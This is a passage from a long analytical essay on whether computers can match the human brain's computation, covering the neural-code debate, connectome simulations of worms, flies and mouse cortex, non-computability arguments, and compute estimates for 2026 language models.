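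Robots face the tightest limit because they have to carry their power supply. This matters for Dettmers's later definition of AGI, which includes physical work. The larger humanoid robots have batteries of about 2 kilowatt-hours, which a computer drawing 2.2 kilowatts would empty in under an hour, even if the robot did not move. An onboard computer is not feasible at 10^18 FLOP/s. The robot could leave the heavy computation to a data centre and keep only its fast reflexes on board, but then it would depend on a radio link and have to wait for each answer. With chips at the conventional limit, 10^15 FLOP/s would take only a few watts, but 10^18 would still drain the battery in about 35 minutes.

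## The argument that we do not know how the brain computes

Chips and power are useful only if someone knows what program to run. Many sceptics think that nobody knows what program would do what the brain does, and they draw three different conclusions. Some say that nobody can estimate R, the operations per second a computer needs. Others say that fast computers will be useless for matching the brain until neuroscientists understand it, which could take a century or more. A few say that no digital computer, however fast, could ever do what the brain does.

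### An unknown code and the size of R

The science writer John Horgan made the point about R in Scientific American's *Artificial brains are imminent...not!* He was answering the neuroscientist Terry Sejnowski, who thought reverse-engineering the brain was becoming more plausible. Horgan discussed Modha's simulation at IBM, which had about as many neurons as a cat's brain, and Markram's more detailed Blue Brain. Markram had accused Modha of "mass deception" because the IBM neurons were so simple. Horgan thought the two simulations were equally far from a real brain. Neither had senses or muscles, and their activity resembled that of a brain asleep or having a seizure.

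Horgan argued that neuroscientists don't know what to include in a simulation because they don't know the neural code, the rule by which spikes represent something such as a colour or a movement. The code might depend on how many spikes a neuron sends in a tenth of a second, or on the timing of each spike to the millisecond. Horgan added that the brain may use many codes and keep changing them. He used a simple spike count to estimate that the brain performs at least 10^15 operations per second.

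The words "at least" don't follow from Horgan's argument. He wrote that the brain may process information both below and above the level of single neurons. R is higher than the spike count if molecules inside the cell carry information, but lower if large groups of neurons carry each signal together, because a program can then simulate the group without simulating each neuron. In Sandberg and Bostrom's table, simulating groups instead of single neurons is enough alone to lower the requirement from 10^18 to 10^15 FLOP/s.

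For computers to fall short of R until 2100, R would have to be very high. If the HPCG record doubles every three years from LineShine's 2.2 × 10^16 FLOP/s, it will reach about 5 × 10^23 FLOP/s by 2100. The peak speed of the largest AI site, growing at the same slow rate, would reach about 2 × 10^28 FLOP/s. Not knowing the neural code is no reason to think that R is higher than either number.

Emulating a brain might not require understanding the neural code. A program that reproduces every spike at the right millisecond also reproduces whatever the spikes encode, just as a scribe can copy a page in a language he can't read. Researchers would need to understand the code only if they wanted to save computation by leaving out detail.

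### The complexity brake

Allen and Greaves agreed that computers would keep getting faster, but doubted that understanding would keep up. They called the obstacle the complexity brake. As scientists look deeper into a natural system, they need more specialised knowledge and more complicated theories, and they often have to revise what they thought they knew. Allen and Greaves were answering a forecast of the singularity for 2045, but in the passages that Wladawsky-Berger (2015) quotes, they predicted that at the end of the century "we will still be wondering if the singularity is near".

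AI Impacts breaks Allen and Greaves's case down by three ways of getting the software. Scientists could understand the brain in detail, copy it without fully understanding it, or build something equivalent from scratch. Allen and Greaves thought that scientists were only beginning to understand the brain and that progress was not speeding up. They argued that copying would fail because a scan shows how the parts connect but not how each one behaves. Their example, which Big Think's *Reaching the Singularity* also reports, was that a complete diagram of a bird's anatomy isn't enough to simulate its flight. They also saw no sign that AI research was accelerating, which they took as evidence against building the software from scratch. That last argument has held up badly, since companies have built very capable AI without understanding the brain.

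AI Impacts' main criticism was that Allen and Greaves did not measure how fast brain science is moving or how far it has to go. Without knowing both, nobody can tell whether it will reach that point by a given date.

Gerald Loeb, a biomedical engineer, made a similar argument in *Why we needn't fear the "singularity"* (2015), using an analogy from astronomy. While planes gave way to jets and then to rockets, astronomers discovered that the universe was vastly larger than they had thought. Similarly, engineers can now put about as many transistors on silicon as the brain has neurons, but neuroscientists have learned that one neuron is far more complicated than one transistor. Loeb granted that the process may eventually end in something like human intelligence, but he gave no date and thought nobody could say how long it would take.

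His analogy has a weakness, because discovering other galaxies did not move the Moon further away, and rockets reached it. The brain's complexity is fixed too. New findings change our estimate of it, and they can also show how to do the same job with less computation. For example, the computation needed to imitate one simulated rat neuron fell about a millionfold as researchers found better models of it.

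### Kurzweil's replies

In 2010 Kurzweil used the human genome to argue that the brain's design can't be very complicated. The genome has 3 billion base pairs (the letters of DNA) at two bits each, or about 800 million bytes. Much of it repeats, so he thought it would compress to 50 million bytes. He attributed half of that to the brain, which gives 25 million bytes, or roughly a million lines of code.

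The biologist PZ Myers, in *Ray Kurzweil Does Not Understand the Brain*, called the premise "utterly false". The genome lists molecular tools and the conditions under which cells use them, and a brain forms only as billions of cells interact during development. His example was RHEB, a protein of 184 amino acids that he estimated would get about 12 bytes in Kurzweil's program. Biologists had to discover by experiment how RHEB works with other proteins to control cell growth, because they could not have worked this out from its sequence.

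Kurzweil answered that he had predicted an understanding of the brain's basic principles within two decades, not one, and had never proposed to build a brain from the genome. He meant only that the brain's design contains a limited amount of information. He added that, by his count, the cerebellum repeats a module of four types of neuron about ten billion times.

Myers (2010), in *Kurzweil still doesn't understand the brain*, replied that the number of transistors in an Intel processor doesn't limit the complexity of the programs people write for it. He also complained that Kurzweil had not said how much we know about the brain or how much we need to know, so there was no trend to extrapolate. AI Impacts made the same complaint about the other side.

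Storing one byte for each synapse in a brain would take at least four million times Kurzweil's 25 million bytes. The genome can't specify that much detail, so most of it must come from development and experience. If the goal is to emulate a particular person, Myers's objection is decisive. Kurzweil's figure is more relevant to a machine that starts simple and learns, but its engineers would still have to supply whatever the chemistry of a living cell contributes.

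Myers mentioned that nobody could yet predict a protein's shape from its sequence, which he called an essential first step. In 2020 DeepMind's program AlphaFold 2 did this for many proteins about as accurately as laboratory methods. It learned from known structures, without a complete theory of how proteins fold. Myers had predicted only that no computer would derive all of an unknown protein's functions by 2020, and he was right about that. But his example now counts against his argument, because AlphaFold shows that a program can sometimes predict what a biological system does before anyone fully understands it.

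In *Kurzweil responds*, Kurzweil (2011) complained that Allen and Greaves's article cited only an essay of his from 2001 and ignored the arguments in his 2005 book. He repeated the point about the genome and added that software improves too. On one planning problem, programs became about 43 million times faster between 1988 and 2003, with a factor of 1,000 coming from faster processors and 43,000 from better methods. But the programmers knew exactly what problem they were solving, while a large part of the work on the brain is finding out what problems it solves.

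Cannon (2011) answered more simply, in *The Singularity Doesn't Need Paul Allen to Understand*, that with good enough scans, people can simulate systems they don't understand. Allen and Greaves had denied this. Researchers have since tried to do this with a computer chip and several animals.

### A chip with known wiring

Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, applied the methods of neuroscience to a machine that engineers already understand completely. They chose the MOS 6502, the processor in the Apple I, a close variant of which was used in the Atari games console. Another team had removed the chip's casing, photographed it under a microscope and traced the connections among its 3,510 transistors. This map made it possible to simulate every transistor well enough to run Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall.

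Jonas and Kording then removed the transistors one at a time, much as neuroscientists study animals with damage to one part of the brain. Removing any one of 1,565 transistors changed nothing, and removing any one of 1,560 others stopped all three games. Each of the other 385 affected only some of the games, which could lead a researcher to conclude wrongly that a transistor was specific to Donkey Kong. Each transistor does a small part of a simple operation, such as adding two bits, and a game fails if it needs that operation. Another method sorted the transistors into several types by their connections, though the chip has only one physical type.

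Even with complete data, standard methods did not reveal how the processor works. This supports Allen and Greaves on understanding, but the study supports Cannon on copying, because the simulated chip plays the games correctly and the programmers needed only the wiring and the behaviour of a single transistor to build it. Jonas and Kording point out that neurons are far more complex than transistors and partly random, and that nobody can yet measure how each neuron turns its inputs into outputs.

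### Three hundred neurons

The worm *C. elegans* has some 300 neurons. In 1986 biologists published its connectome, a map of all the neurons and the connections between them, which showed about 5,000 chemical synapses and 600 gap junctions (direct electrical contacts). A home computer has enough speed and memory to simulate such a network, but forty years after the map was published, no program reproduces the worm's full range of behaviour.

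The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* describes the main attempts. OpenWorm, a volunteer project that started in 2011, has a simulated worm that can do basic crawling but doesn't yet follow smells, seek out a comfortable temperature or learn. Its neurons send signals to its muscles, but its body's movements don't feed back to its senses.

BAAIWorm, which Zhao and colleagues published in 2024, includes that feedback. It combines detailed models of 136 neurons with a simulated body of 96 muscles, and it zigzags towards an attractive chemical as real worms do. *The embodied brain* (2026), a review of such models, notes that both the connections and the muscles follow real anatomy. But zigzagging is the only behaviour BAAIWorm reproduces. Its makers could check their neuron models against electrical recordings for only five neurons, and they used a program to adjust the synapses until the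 whole network's activity resembled recordings from real worms.

The worm's wiring diagram omits much of what determines how signals travel. In 2023 Francesco Randi and colleagues used light to activate neurons in the worm's head one by one, and measured how signals travelled between 23,433 pairs of neurons. The signals often differed from what the wiring predicts, because neurons also release chemicals, such as neuropeptides, that act outside the synapses. No worm simulation includes neuropeptides yet. Even between two worms of the same age, up to half of the synaptic connections can differ.

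In 2024, Simeon and colleagues tried a method that does not need a map of the worm's wiring. They trained artificial networks on recordings of neural activity from 284 worms, and the networks could then predict a worm's neural activity for up to about 20 seconds. They estimated that extending this to two minutes would take recordings from roughly 8,400 worms.

The worm is strong evidence that computing speed isn't the main obstacle to brain emulation. It is weaker evidence about human brains, because most of the worm's neurons send graded signals instead of spikes, and it relies unusually heavily on chemicals that spread between cells.

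### Flies

Fruit flies have far more neurons than worms, but simulations of flies have gone better. One model of the fly's brain used very simple neurons, with connection strengths taken from the connectome. It predicted which neurons drive feeding and grooming, and experiments on living flies confirmed most of the predictions.

Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer and colleagues (2026), in *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome*, extended this approach to a fly's brain and nerve cord, with 172,433 neurons and 35.7 million synapses. They kept the earlier model's settings and trained nothing. They then connected the network to a simulated body, so that smells made its sensory neurons fire and its motor neurons moved the legs.

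The simulated fly had to find 32 odour sources hidden behind walls in nine arenas, and it reached 95% of them. When Minnick and colleagues scrambled the wiring but kept the number of connections each neuron had, the fly reached only 18%. When they replayed the original fly's leg commands with its senses switched off, it reached 2%. So the behaviour depended on both the measured wiring and sensory feedback. The fly could also learn to avoid an odour after Minnick and colleagues added a rule by which dopamine weakens certain synapses.

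This result counts against Allen and Greaves's claim that copying can't work without a good understanding of the parts. However, Minnick and colleagues hand-wrote the rules that connect the network to the body. The firing of the motor neurons controls the gait, but one of these rules turns that firing into forward steps, so the network did not produce walking entirely by itself.

They also tested 15 pathways whose role in living flies was already known. Seven met the criteria that the team had written down beforehand, four failed, and the other four worked only in part or under special conditions. The failures are informative:

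- A large neuron called the giant fibre makes a real fly jump. In the simulation it fired but could not activate the jump muscle's motor neuron, because the map leaves out the electrical contacts between them. Once the team added a connection by hand, it worked.
- A real odour activates 5 to 10% of the cells that store smell memories. In the simulation it activated 68%, until the team reduced the strength of one class of synapse to 15%.
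- One kind of steering neuron turns a living fly towards its own side, but it turned the simulated fly away.

Other researchers use the connectome as the starting structure of a controller, as in *Whole-Brain Connectomic Graph Model Enables Whole-Body Locomotion Control in Fruit Fly* (2026). When training can fill in what the map leaves out, good performance is weaker evidence of how much of the behaviour comes from the wiring.

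### The mouse cortex

In November 2025, American and Japanese researchers presented a simulation of the whole mouse cortex on the supercomputer Fugaku. University of Electro-Communications (2025), one of the institutions involved, reports that the simulation had almost ten million neurons and 26 billion synapses in 86 connected regions. The program divides each neuron into many compartments and tracks the voltage in each. According to *Simulation of How Brain Works* (2025), simulating one second of activity took about 32 seconds.

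The Allen Institute, which led the American side of the project, says the simulated cortex was in a resting state. It had no body and performed no task. Anton Arkhipov, one of the project's leaders, called the simulation "a technical milestone" in a statement quoted by GeekWire and said it gave the team confidence that much larger models were achievable.

The run also gives a rough check on R. Feng and colleagues estimate its speed at 7.31 petaFLOP/s. If it took 32 seconds at that speed to simulate one second of activity, a real-time version would need about 2.3 × 10^17 FLOP/s, or 2.6 × 10^10 per neuron. At the same rate, the human brain's 86 billion neurons would take 2.2 × 10^21 FLOP/s, twice Dettmers's figure. This estimate is based on one detailed program, which may use much more computation than necessary, though nobody has shown that even this much detail is enough to reproduce a mouse's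 behavior.

| Simulation | Neurons | Behaviour reproduced | Main gaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenWorm, from 2011 | About 300 | Basic crawling | Following smells, learning, feedback from the senses |
| BAAIWorm, 2024 | 136 | Zigzagging towards a chemical | Every other behaviour, and more than half the neurons |
| Fly brain and nerve cord, 2026 | 172,433 | Finding odours, learning to avoid them | Electrical contacts, normal background activity |
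| Mouse cortex, 2025 | About 9 million | None | A body, the senses, the rest of the brain |
| CerebroSim, 2026 | 86 billion | None | Real wiring, learning |

The two largest simulations reproduce no behaviour. Their makers had some of the fastest computers in the world but lacked data about real brains. The largest piece of human brain mapped at the level of synapses is about one cubic millimetre, and researchers have fully checked only 104 of its roughly 16,000 cells.

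### How fast the data are improving

The 2025 report gives some of the measurements that AI Impacts found missing from the debate. Since 2008, the rate at which researchers can record neural activity (neurons times readings per second) has grown about a hundredfold, doubling about every two and a half years. That is roughly the pace Dettmers expected of computers. The cost of mapping has also fallen, from about $16,500 per neuron for the original worm connectome to about $100 for recent work on zebrafish larvae, halving about every five years.

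At $100 each, mapping 86 billion neurons would cost $8.6 trillion. If the cost keeps halving every five years, the total would fall to around $300 million by 2100. This estimate extrapolates from two data points, and human neurons are larger and harder to trace than fish neurons, but it makes a complete map of a human brain this century look plausible.

Recording what all those neurons do is harder. Microscopes can spend years scanning a dead brain, but researchers can record activity only from a living one, and they have not yet captured 90% of the neurons at once in any animal, even the worm. According to the report, physical limits will probably keep recordings of mammal brains incomplete for the foreseeable future. It proposes studying worms, fish and flies to learn how a neuron's structure determines its behaviour, then applying those rules to maps of larger brains.

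If such rules exist, the complexity brake may be weak, but Allen and Greaves could be right about the end of the century if every type of neuron needs its own long investigation. Past progress is a poor guide to which is true, because fewer than 500 people in the world work directly on brain emulation, by the report's estimate, and a much larger effort might move faster.

Slow progress in understanding the brain is therefore a reasonable argument that emulating a human brain will take a long time, but it has no bearing on when computers will match the brain's arithmetic speed. We also can't derive a date for emulation from it, since nobody knows how much detail an emulation needs.

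### Could any digital computer do it?

More data and faster chips would make no difference if the brain does something that no digital computer can do. The article excerpted by the Genetic Literacy Project reports that many scientists think a computer could in theory equal the brain, given enough power and an understanding of how the brain works. Nicolelis disagrees, and he and the mathematician Cicurel gave their reasons in *The Relativistic Brain* (2015).

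They argue from physics that a digital machine can't exactly represent the electromagnetic fields that currents in the brain's fibres create. A computer can represent spikes as ones and zeros because they are all-or-nothing events, but these fields vary continuously, and they also influence when neurons fire. They also argue from mathematics that many systems of interacting parts have no solution that can be written as a formula, and that most mathematical functions aren't computable, meaning that no program can work out their values for every input.

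The standard reply is that a computer doesn't need to be exact, because it can approximate a continuous process as closely as anyone needs by using more digits and shorter time steps. Mathematicians have no practical formula for three bodies that orbit one another, for example, but engineers still steer spacecraft by calculating the motion in small steps. Most functions are not computable, but this doesn't show that the brain's behaviour is one of them.

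Noise determines how precise the approximation has to be. If a neuron's voltage varies over a range of 100 millivolts, with random jitter of about 0.1 millivolts, differences smaller than the jitter can't reliably carry information. The neuron can then use only around 1,000 distinct levels, which a computer can store in 10 bits.

This reply assumes that the physical laws at work in the brain are computable. Every well-tested law seems to be, at least in ordinary conditions. In 1981 the mathematicians Marian Pour-El and Ian Richards found that the standard wave equation can have a non-computable solution even when the starting wave is computable. But the starting wave has to be irregular in a special way, and nobody has found such a wave in nature.

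The reply also depends on what counts as a match. In a chaotic system, tiny errors grow quickly. If the error in a simulated brain doubled every 10 milliseconds (an invented figure), following the real brain for one second would take 100 extra bits of precision in every number, and following it for a minute would take 6,000. No one could measure a brain that precisely. But even a perfect biological duplicate would diverge from the original, because random noise would affect the two differently. A fair standard is therefore that the simulation behaves as the brain might have behaved.

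Even if this reply is right, it shows only that R is finite. A computer could in principle approximate the motion of every molecule in the brain, but Sandberg and Bostrom estimate that this would take 10^43 FLOP/s, which no foreseeable machine will reach.

### Gödel's theorem and quantum physics

The physicist Roger Penrose argued in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) and *Shadows of the Mind* (1994) that human thought isn't computable. He started from Kurt Gödel's 1931 proof that, for any consistent set of formal rules strong enough to include ordinary arithmetic, there is a true statement about numbers that the rules can't prove. A mathematician who trusts the rules can still see that the statement is true. Penrose concluded that the mathematician must be using more than these rules and, because this holds for any set of rules, that no program can capture what mathematicians do.

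The weak step is the assumption that the mathematician can trust the rules. Gödel's statement is certain to be true only if the rules are consistent, meaning that they never prove a contradiction. A program that describes how a mathematician thinks is probably enormous, and the mathematician may have no way to check that it is consistent. People also make mistakes, so the program may well be inconsistent. Alan Turing, who devised the mathematical model of the digital computer, made a similar reply in 1950, noting that people often give wrong answers themselves.

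Penrose accepted that the known laws of physics are computable, so his argument required an undiscovered law that is not. He proposed that the non-computable process occurs when a quantum system, which can be in several states at once, settles into one. He and the anaesthetist Stuart Hameroff suggested that this happens in microtubules. In 2000 the physicist Max Tegmark calculated that such combined states would last only about 10^-13 seconds in a warm brain, far too short to affect a spike, which takes about a millisecond. Hameroff and colleagues disputed Tegmark's assumptions and calculated 10 to 100 microseconds.

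Penrose's conclusion would not follow even if the quantum states lasted longer. An ordinary computer can simulate any system that obeys standard quantum mechanics, although the work may double with each particle added. If the brain were a standard quantum computer, R would therefore still exist, though it might be extremely high. Penrose's claim depends on physics that no experiment has yet detected.

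### What brains are made of

In a 2012 essay for Turing's centenary, the Cambridge physiologist Dennis Bray argued that the obstacle is the material computers are made of. A synapse contains hundreds of different proteins, he wrote, so representing one with a single line of code is naive. Living cells are soft and changeable, and they record past experience in their chemistry. Since nobody knew how to reproduce emotion, creativity or consciousness in a machine, he thought the microchip might lack something important.

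The missing element could equally well be the right program, and Bray gave no reason to rule that out. He also recommended other materials only for reproducing the human brain itself, and thought circuits of copper and silicon were the right choice for building ever more intelligent machines.

Rodney Brooks, in the same set, worried that Turing's idea of computation might be too limited for biology. Turing modelled his machine on a person calculating with pencil and paper, and neuroscientists later modelled the brain on Turing's machine. Brooks thought this circular borrowing kept researchers from finding better ideas, but he didn't claim to have proved that a computer can't simulate a brain. Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of DeepMind, recommended studying the brain's algorithms, such as the way it tracks location, which engineers could then run on ordinary chips.

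Borjan Milinkovic and Jaan Aru give a recent version of the argument from materials in *On biological and artificial consciousness* (2025). In their view, which they call "biological computationalism", the brain computes, but differently from a digital machine. It mixes discrete events such as spikes with continuous processes such as the spread of chemicals and electric fields. Its levels of organisation also depend on one another so closely that nobody can separate the program from the material that runs it. They suggest that brains evolved this way to save energy.

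They conclude that current AI systems are unlikely to be conscious in the way that living things are. They don't estimate the brain's operations per second or argue that computers will fail to match its abilities. Their point about levels would still matter for brain emulation, because it amounts to denying the scale separation that Sandberg and Bostrom thought an emulation needs.

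## Whether a machine needs as much computation as the brain

Dettmers estimated how much the brain computes and also predicted when human-like AI would arrive, but such AI may need less computation than the brain performs. A program could copy the brain's useful steps, so it would need no more operations per second than the brain, provided that a computer can copy each step with about one operation. Another method could need far fewer. Even if the brain performs at least 10^21 operations per second, as Dettmers calculated, the minimum needed to do its job might be 10^21 or 10^14. His date for AI holds only if that minimum is roughly equal to the number the brain performs.

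### The argument from evolution

Dettmers defended this premise mostly by arguing from the amount of food a brain needs. He wrote that each species has almost exactly as many neurons as it can find food for, and that people can support so many only because cooking makes food easier to digest. He reasoned that evolution should put the most pressure on the organ that uses the most food, so a brain very likely does the best information processing possible on its owner's diet. He also pointed out that the brain has hundreds of types of neuron, and that distantly related species share circuits inherited from an ancestor that lived hundreds of millions of years ago. He wrote that engineers would have to combine something like 10,000 different designs of convolutional network to match this variety, and he doubted that one simple, general design could do as much.

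Idle neurons would waste food, which is a good reason to think that most of the brain's activity is useful to the animal, but a weaker reason to think that a machine needs the same activity. Brains evolved under pressure to save food rather than operations, and they are built from slow cells. Byrnes (2023), in *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, suggests that the whole cerebellum is a workaround for slow signals between neurons. If he is right, a chip could do without the cerebellum, which contains most of the brain's neurons, because signals in a chip travel millions of times faster.

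Old neural circuits aren't always the best, because evolution can keep a design for hundreds of millions of years when changing it would be too disruptive. In every vertebrate, for example, the eye's nerve fibres run in front of the light detectors, which leaves a blind spot where the fibres exit. Octopus eyes don't have this fault.

The human brain also had little time to adapt to the work that people most want from AI. In a 2018 interview that Byrnes quotes, Paul Christiano said that playing chess much better than a human takes a brain "very much smaller than an insect brain". As a rough check, Byrnes compared a superhuman chess network, which probably has fewer than 50 million adjustable numbers, with a honey bee, which has perhaps a billion synapses. Human brains turned out to be very inefficient at chess, which people had regarded as a test of high intelligence. Christiano thought science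 makes better use of the brain than chess does, though he said it isn't clear how much better.

### Unknown algorithms and better ones

Dettmers also argued that because we don't know how the brain learns, it is naive to think we can outwit it. But the chess programmers succeeded without knowing how a grandmaster's brain works. Our ignorance is a better reason not to be confident that engineers will find an efficient method for everything else a brain does. Byrnes disagrees with Dettmers on almost every other point, but he puts this possibility first among the ways his own low estimate could be badly wrong. Researchers might miss a principle that saves the brain many powers of ten in computation, and make up for it with bigger computers.

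Dettmers also complained that nobody can refute the claim that better algorithms will come. Finding one would prove the claim, but until then its supporters can always say that the discovery is still ahead. That is true of any prediction without a deadline. His own premise is easier to test. A single machine that did everything a brain does with far less computation would refute it, and until one exists, we can test the premise one ability at a time.

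We can also test it on his own arithmetic. His model needs 2.5 × 10^10 multiplications to update one Purkinje cell, because it pairs every input with every entry in the filter. The fast Fourier transform, which programmers have had since the 1960s, gives the same result apart from rounding with only about 1.3 × 10^8 multiplications, some 200 times fewer. It converts the inputs and the filter into sums of waves, multiplies the waves and converts the product back. Without any new knowledge of the brain, this method reduces the total for all the Purkinje cells from 5 × 10^20 operations per second to about 2.6 × 10^18.

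### Birds and aeroplanes

Dettmers attributed the best-known reply, an analogy with flight, to Yann LeCun, one of the inventors of convolutional networks. A full description of how a bird flies is extremely complicated, and every detail matters. An aeroplane flies better in many ways, yet the flow of air around its wing explains most of how it flies. Intelligence might also rest on a simple principle underneath the biological detail.

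Dettmers agreed that AI doesn't have to copy everything in the brain, but he thought the real question was what it could leave out. He asked why, if a neuron works much like a small convolutional network, anyone should call that model too complex and look for a simpler one.

The best answer to him is that engineers can find out by experiment which details matter. They can leave a detail out, see whether the machine still does the job, and put it back if it doesn't. The comparison with flight has limits. Aeroplane designers knew they wanted to carry a load through the air, but nobody has an equally clear statement of what general intelligence has to do. Aeroplanes also still can't do some things that birds can, such as land on a twig or get their energy from insects. LeCun's optimism about simplicity didn't come from a low estimate of the brain's computing power. According to Valentino Zocca,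 who commented on Dettmers's essay, LeCun said in a talk that the brain performs about 10^18 to 10^20 operations per second.

### The brain as an upper bound

Byrnes asked how much computation it would take, about three years after people learn how to build such a machine, to run one that can invent science and technology as well as the mathematician John von Neumann could. He treated the brain's computation as an upper limit. Some people expect machines to need far less than this, because the brain did not evolve to write code. Others expect machines to need far more for a long time, because programmers would have to reproduce the many finely tuned mechanisms that evolved in the brain.

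Byrnes mostly rejected the pessimistic view because he thought a small team could find the necessary fine-tuning by trial and error. But he wasn't very sympathetic to the optimistic view either, because he thought most proposals for a better design were either things the brain already does or worse. Leaving out functions such as smell might halve the computation needed.

Byrnes's estimate starts from Carlsmith's count of spikes. He took the lower end for most inputs, which gave 10^13 to 10^14 spikes arriving at synapses per second, and allowed 1 FLOP for each, for a total of at most 10^14 FLOP/s. He thought the real requirement was probably much lower, because this figure is still for imitating neurons. A laptop that multiplies two numbers by simulating every transistor of a pocket calculator does thousands of times more work than one that multiplies them directly. Byrnes thought running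 the brain's algorithm directly would take perhaps 100 times less computation than imitating neurons, though he admitted that he gave no justification for the number.

In 2025 he added an example from video games. The Super Nintendo console of 1990 ran at about 3 megahertz. A programmer trying to imitate it perfectly struggled to do so in real time on a 3-gigahertz PC, which was a thousand times faster. Emulators that were only good enough to play the games had worked well on 25-megahertz PCs in the 1990s. The computation needed therefore depends heavily on how exact the imitation has to be. But even the less exact emulators needed a processor about eight times as fast as the original, as well as special fixes for particular games. Anyone imitating a brain inexactly would have to know which errors are harmless.

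Nvidia's RTX 4090, a high-end gaming card of early 2023, performs about 8 × 10^13 FLOP/s. Byrnes gave a 75% chance that a PC with one such card could run his von Neumann machine at human speed. At the time, forecasters on the website Metaculus gave a median estimate of 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s for a machine that Byrnes considered much less capable. Nobody can check Byrnes's forecast until someone builds the machine, which is the weakness Dettmers complained of.

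Jacob Cannell raised the most serious objections. Each neuron connects to only a tiny fraction of the others, so a GPU that multiplied a full grid of possible connections would mostly multiply by zero. Cannell calculated that running a brain model this way would take closer to 10^17 FLOP/s. If the program reads only the real connections, memory becomes the bottleneck, and the model needs about 100 GPUs instead of one.

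Byrnes answered that a machine needn't store 10^14 synapses, because an adult knows only about 10 gigabytes of information. He raised this estimate to 100 gigabytes after a reader reminded him of Kim Peek, who is said to have memorised at least 9,000 books almost word for word. Cannell replied that compressed knowledge takes more computation to use. A program can look up one entry in a large, well-organised table in a few steps, whereas a compact network has to use all its numbers for every answer.

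Byrnes and Cannell compared GPT-3's computation with the brain's. Byrnes assumed that language takes up a tenth of the cortex and that a thought lasts 0.3 seconds. He estimated that the brain uses 3 × 10^12 FLOP for a thought and GPT-3 uses about 3 × 10^11 for a comparable step. Cannell estimated 8 × 10^11 FLOP for GPT-3 and between 3 × 10^11 and 3 × 10^12 for the brain. Both found the amounts similar, within a factor of about ten. However, the comparison depends on what they chose to count as one thought, and GPT-3 reasoned much worse than a person.

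### What a model of 2026 computes

Newer models make a better test. Companies rarely publish the size of their strongest models, but Mistral (2026), a French AI company, reports that its publicly downloadable Mistral Large 4 has 1.05 trillion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), of which 52 billion are active at a time. Only some are active because the model contains 128 specialised subnetworks, and each step uses only four of them and one that is always on (news.at, *Mistral Large 4*).

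Each active parameter takes one multiplication and one addition per token, so

2 × 52 × 10^9 ≈ 10^11 FLOP per token.

Artificial Analysis' *Mistral* measured the preview version at 93 tokens per second. At 100 tokens per second, the model needs about 10^13 FLOP/s, and somewhat more when it processes a long text. DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model, needs slightly less. *DeepSeek V4 Pro Gets Refreshed* reports 49 billion active parameters and 78 tokens per second, which works out to about 8 × 10^12 FLOP/s.

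That is the bottom of Carlsmith's range for the brain, a hundredth of 10^15 and a hundred-millionth of Dettmers's figure of 10^21. At 40% of its peak, all of Colossus 2 could do the arithmetic for about 42 million copies of Mistral Large 4, and their combined total would still be below Dettmers's figure.

Operations per second may understate how much computation the model needs, because it can generate many tokens to solve a hard problem. Counting operations per task avoids this. A brain running at 10^15 FLOP/s performs 3.6 × 10^18 operations in an hour, enough for Mistral Large 4 to write 35 million tokens, or as much text as a few hundred novels. If the brain runs at 10^21 FLOP/s, an hour of its computation would be enough for 35 trillion tokens.

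Dettmers's point about memory does apply here. The arithmetic uses only 1% of one H100's peak speed. But if each parameter takes one byte, reading the active parameters for every token requires about 5 × 10^12 bytes per second, about 1.5 times what an H100 can read. All 1.05 trillion parameters also have to be in memory, and the examples in Mistral's documentation use eight GPUs.

Language models have become much more capable since 2020 while using less computation per token. GPT-3 used all of its 175 billion parameters for every token, which took 3.5 × 10^11 FLOP, more than three times as much as Mistral Large 4. Better methods and more training compensated for the reduction. This is direct evidence against the idea that a given ability requires a fixed number of operations.

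### What the models can and can't do

The low operation count matters because the models can do more than simple things. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that in April 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute found that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 could complete a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network, which would take an expert an estimated 20 hours. Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter *AI #196*, from late November, reports that Anthropic's model Claude and Levent Alpoge proved the Riemann Hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers open since 1859. Anthropic then used Claude to shorten the computer-checkable proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000.

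OpenAI and Anthropic don't publish the size of their strongest models. Even a model with a hundred times as many active parameters as Mistral Large 4 would need only 10^15 FLOP/s at the same speed, though a company can run many copies on one problem. Gerke notes in *Large 4* that the strongest OpenAI and Anthropic models are well ahead of Mistral's at programming. Mistral reports that its model solved 18 of 19 hacking exercises within 40 minutes.

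The models are less dependable over long stretches of work. On AutomationBench, a test of tasks with many steps, Mistral reports that Large 4 succeeds 59.9% of the time, up from 6.3% for its predecessor, but that still leaves about four failures in ten. Small error rates add up quickly over many steps. If a model gets each step right 98% of the time and doesn't catch and correct its errors, it will finish 32 steps without a mistake about half the time, but 300 steps only about once in 400 attempts. In *AI #197*, Mowshowitz judged OpenAI's newest model, GPT-6.2 Astra, smarter than earlier ones but less useful in many ways. He also thinks that AI systems remain remarkably bad at writing.

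None of these results involves a body. Mistral Large 4 takes in text and images, and DeepSeek V4 Pro takes in only text, while much of the brain is used for seeing, balancing and moving. Proving a theorem or breaking into a simulated network is therefore no evidence of how much computation those tasks need.

Dettmers made a similar point in 2015, when image programs had begun to beat people at naming objects. He wrote that naming objects is not the purpose of vision. He could look at a plant whose name he didn't know and tell how much water it needed and how it grew. He also described Genie, a girl who spent most of her childhood locked in a room and never fully learned to speak, but could communicate with strangers without words. An image program would have beaten her on any standard test. He expected that machines would not be able to judge a plant this way "for quite some time", but models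 that accept photographs now routinely answer such questions. His wider warning still holds, because a high score can come from a much narrower ability than the one the test is named after.

On this evidence, expert work in language, programming and some mathematics takes far less than 10^21 FLOP/s, and published model sizes suggest it may take less than 10^15. M is still unknown for a machine that does everything a person does. The missing abilities might require much more computation, or they might require different training and better methods with the same amount of computation. Byrnes expects the latter. He thinks people's main advantage is the ability to work out how to do something they have never done before, and he doesn't believe it comes from a larger store of knowledge.

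### Learning

Brains and models also have to learn. Thirty years is about 10^9 seconds, so a brain running at 10^15 FLOP/s performs about 10^24 operations by age 30, and one running at 10^21 FLOP/s performs about 10^30.

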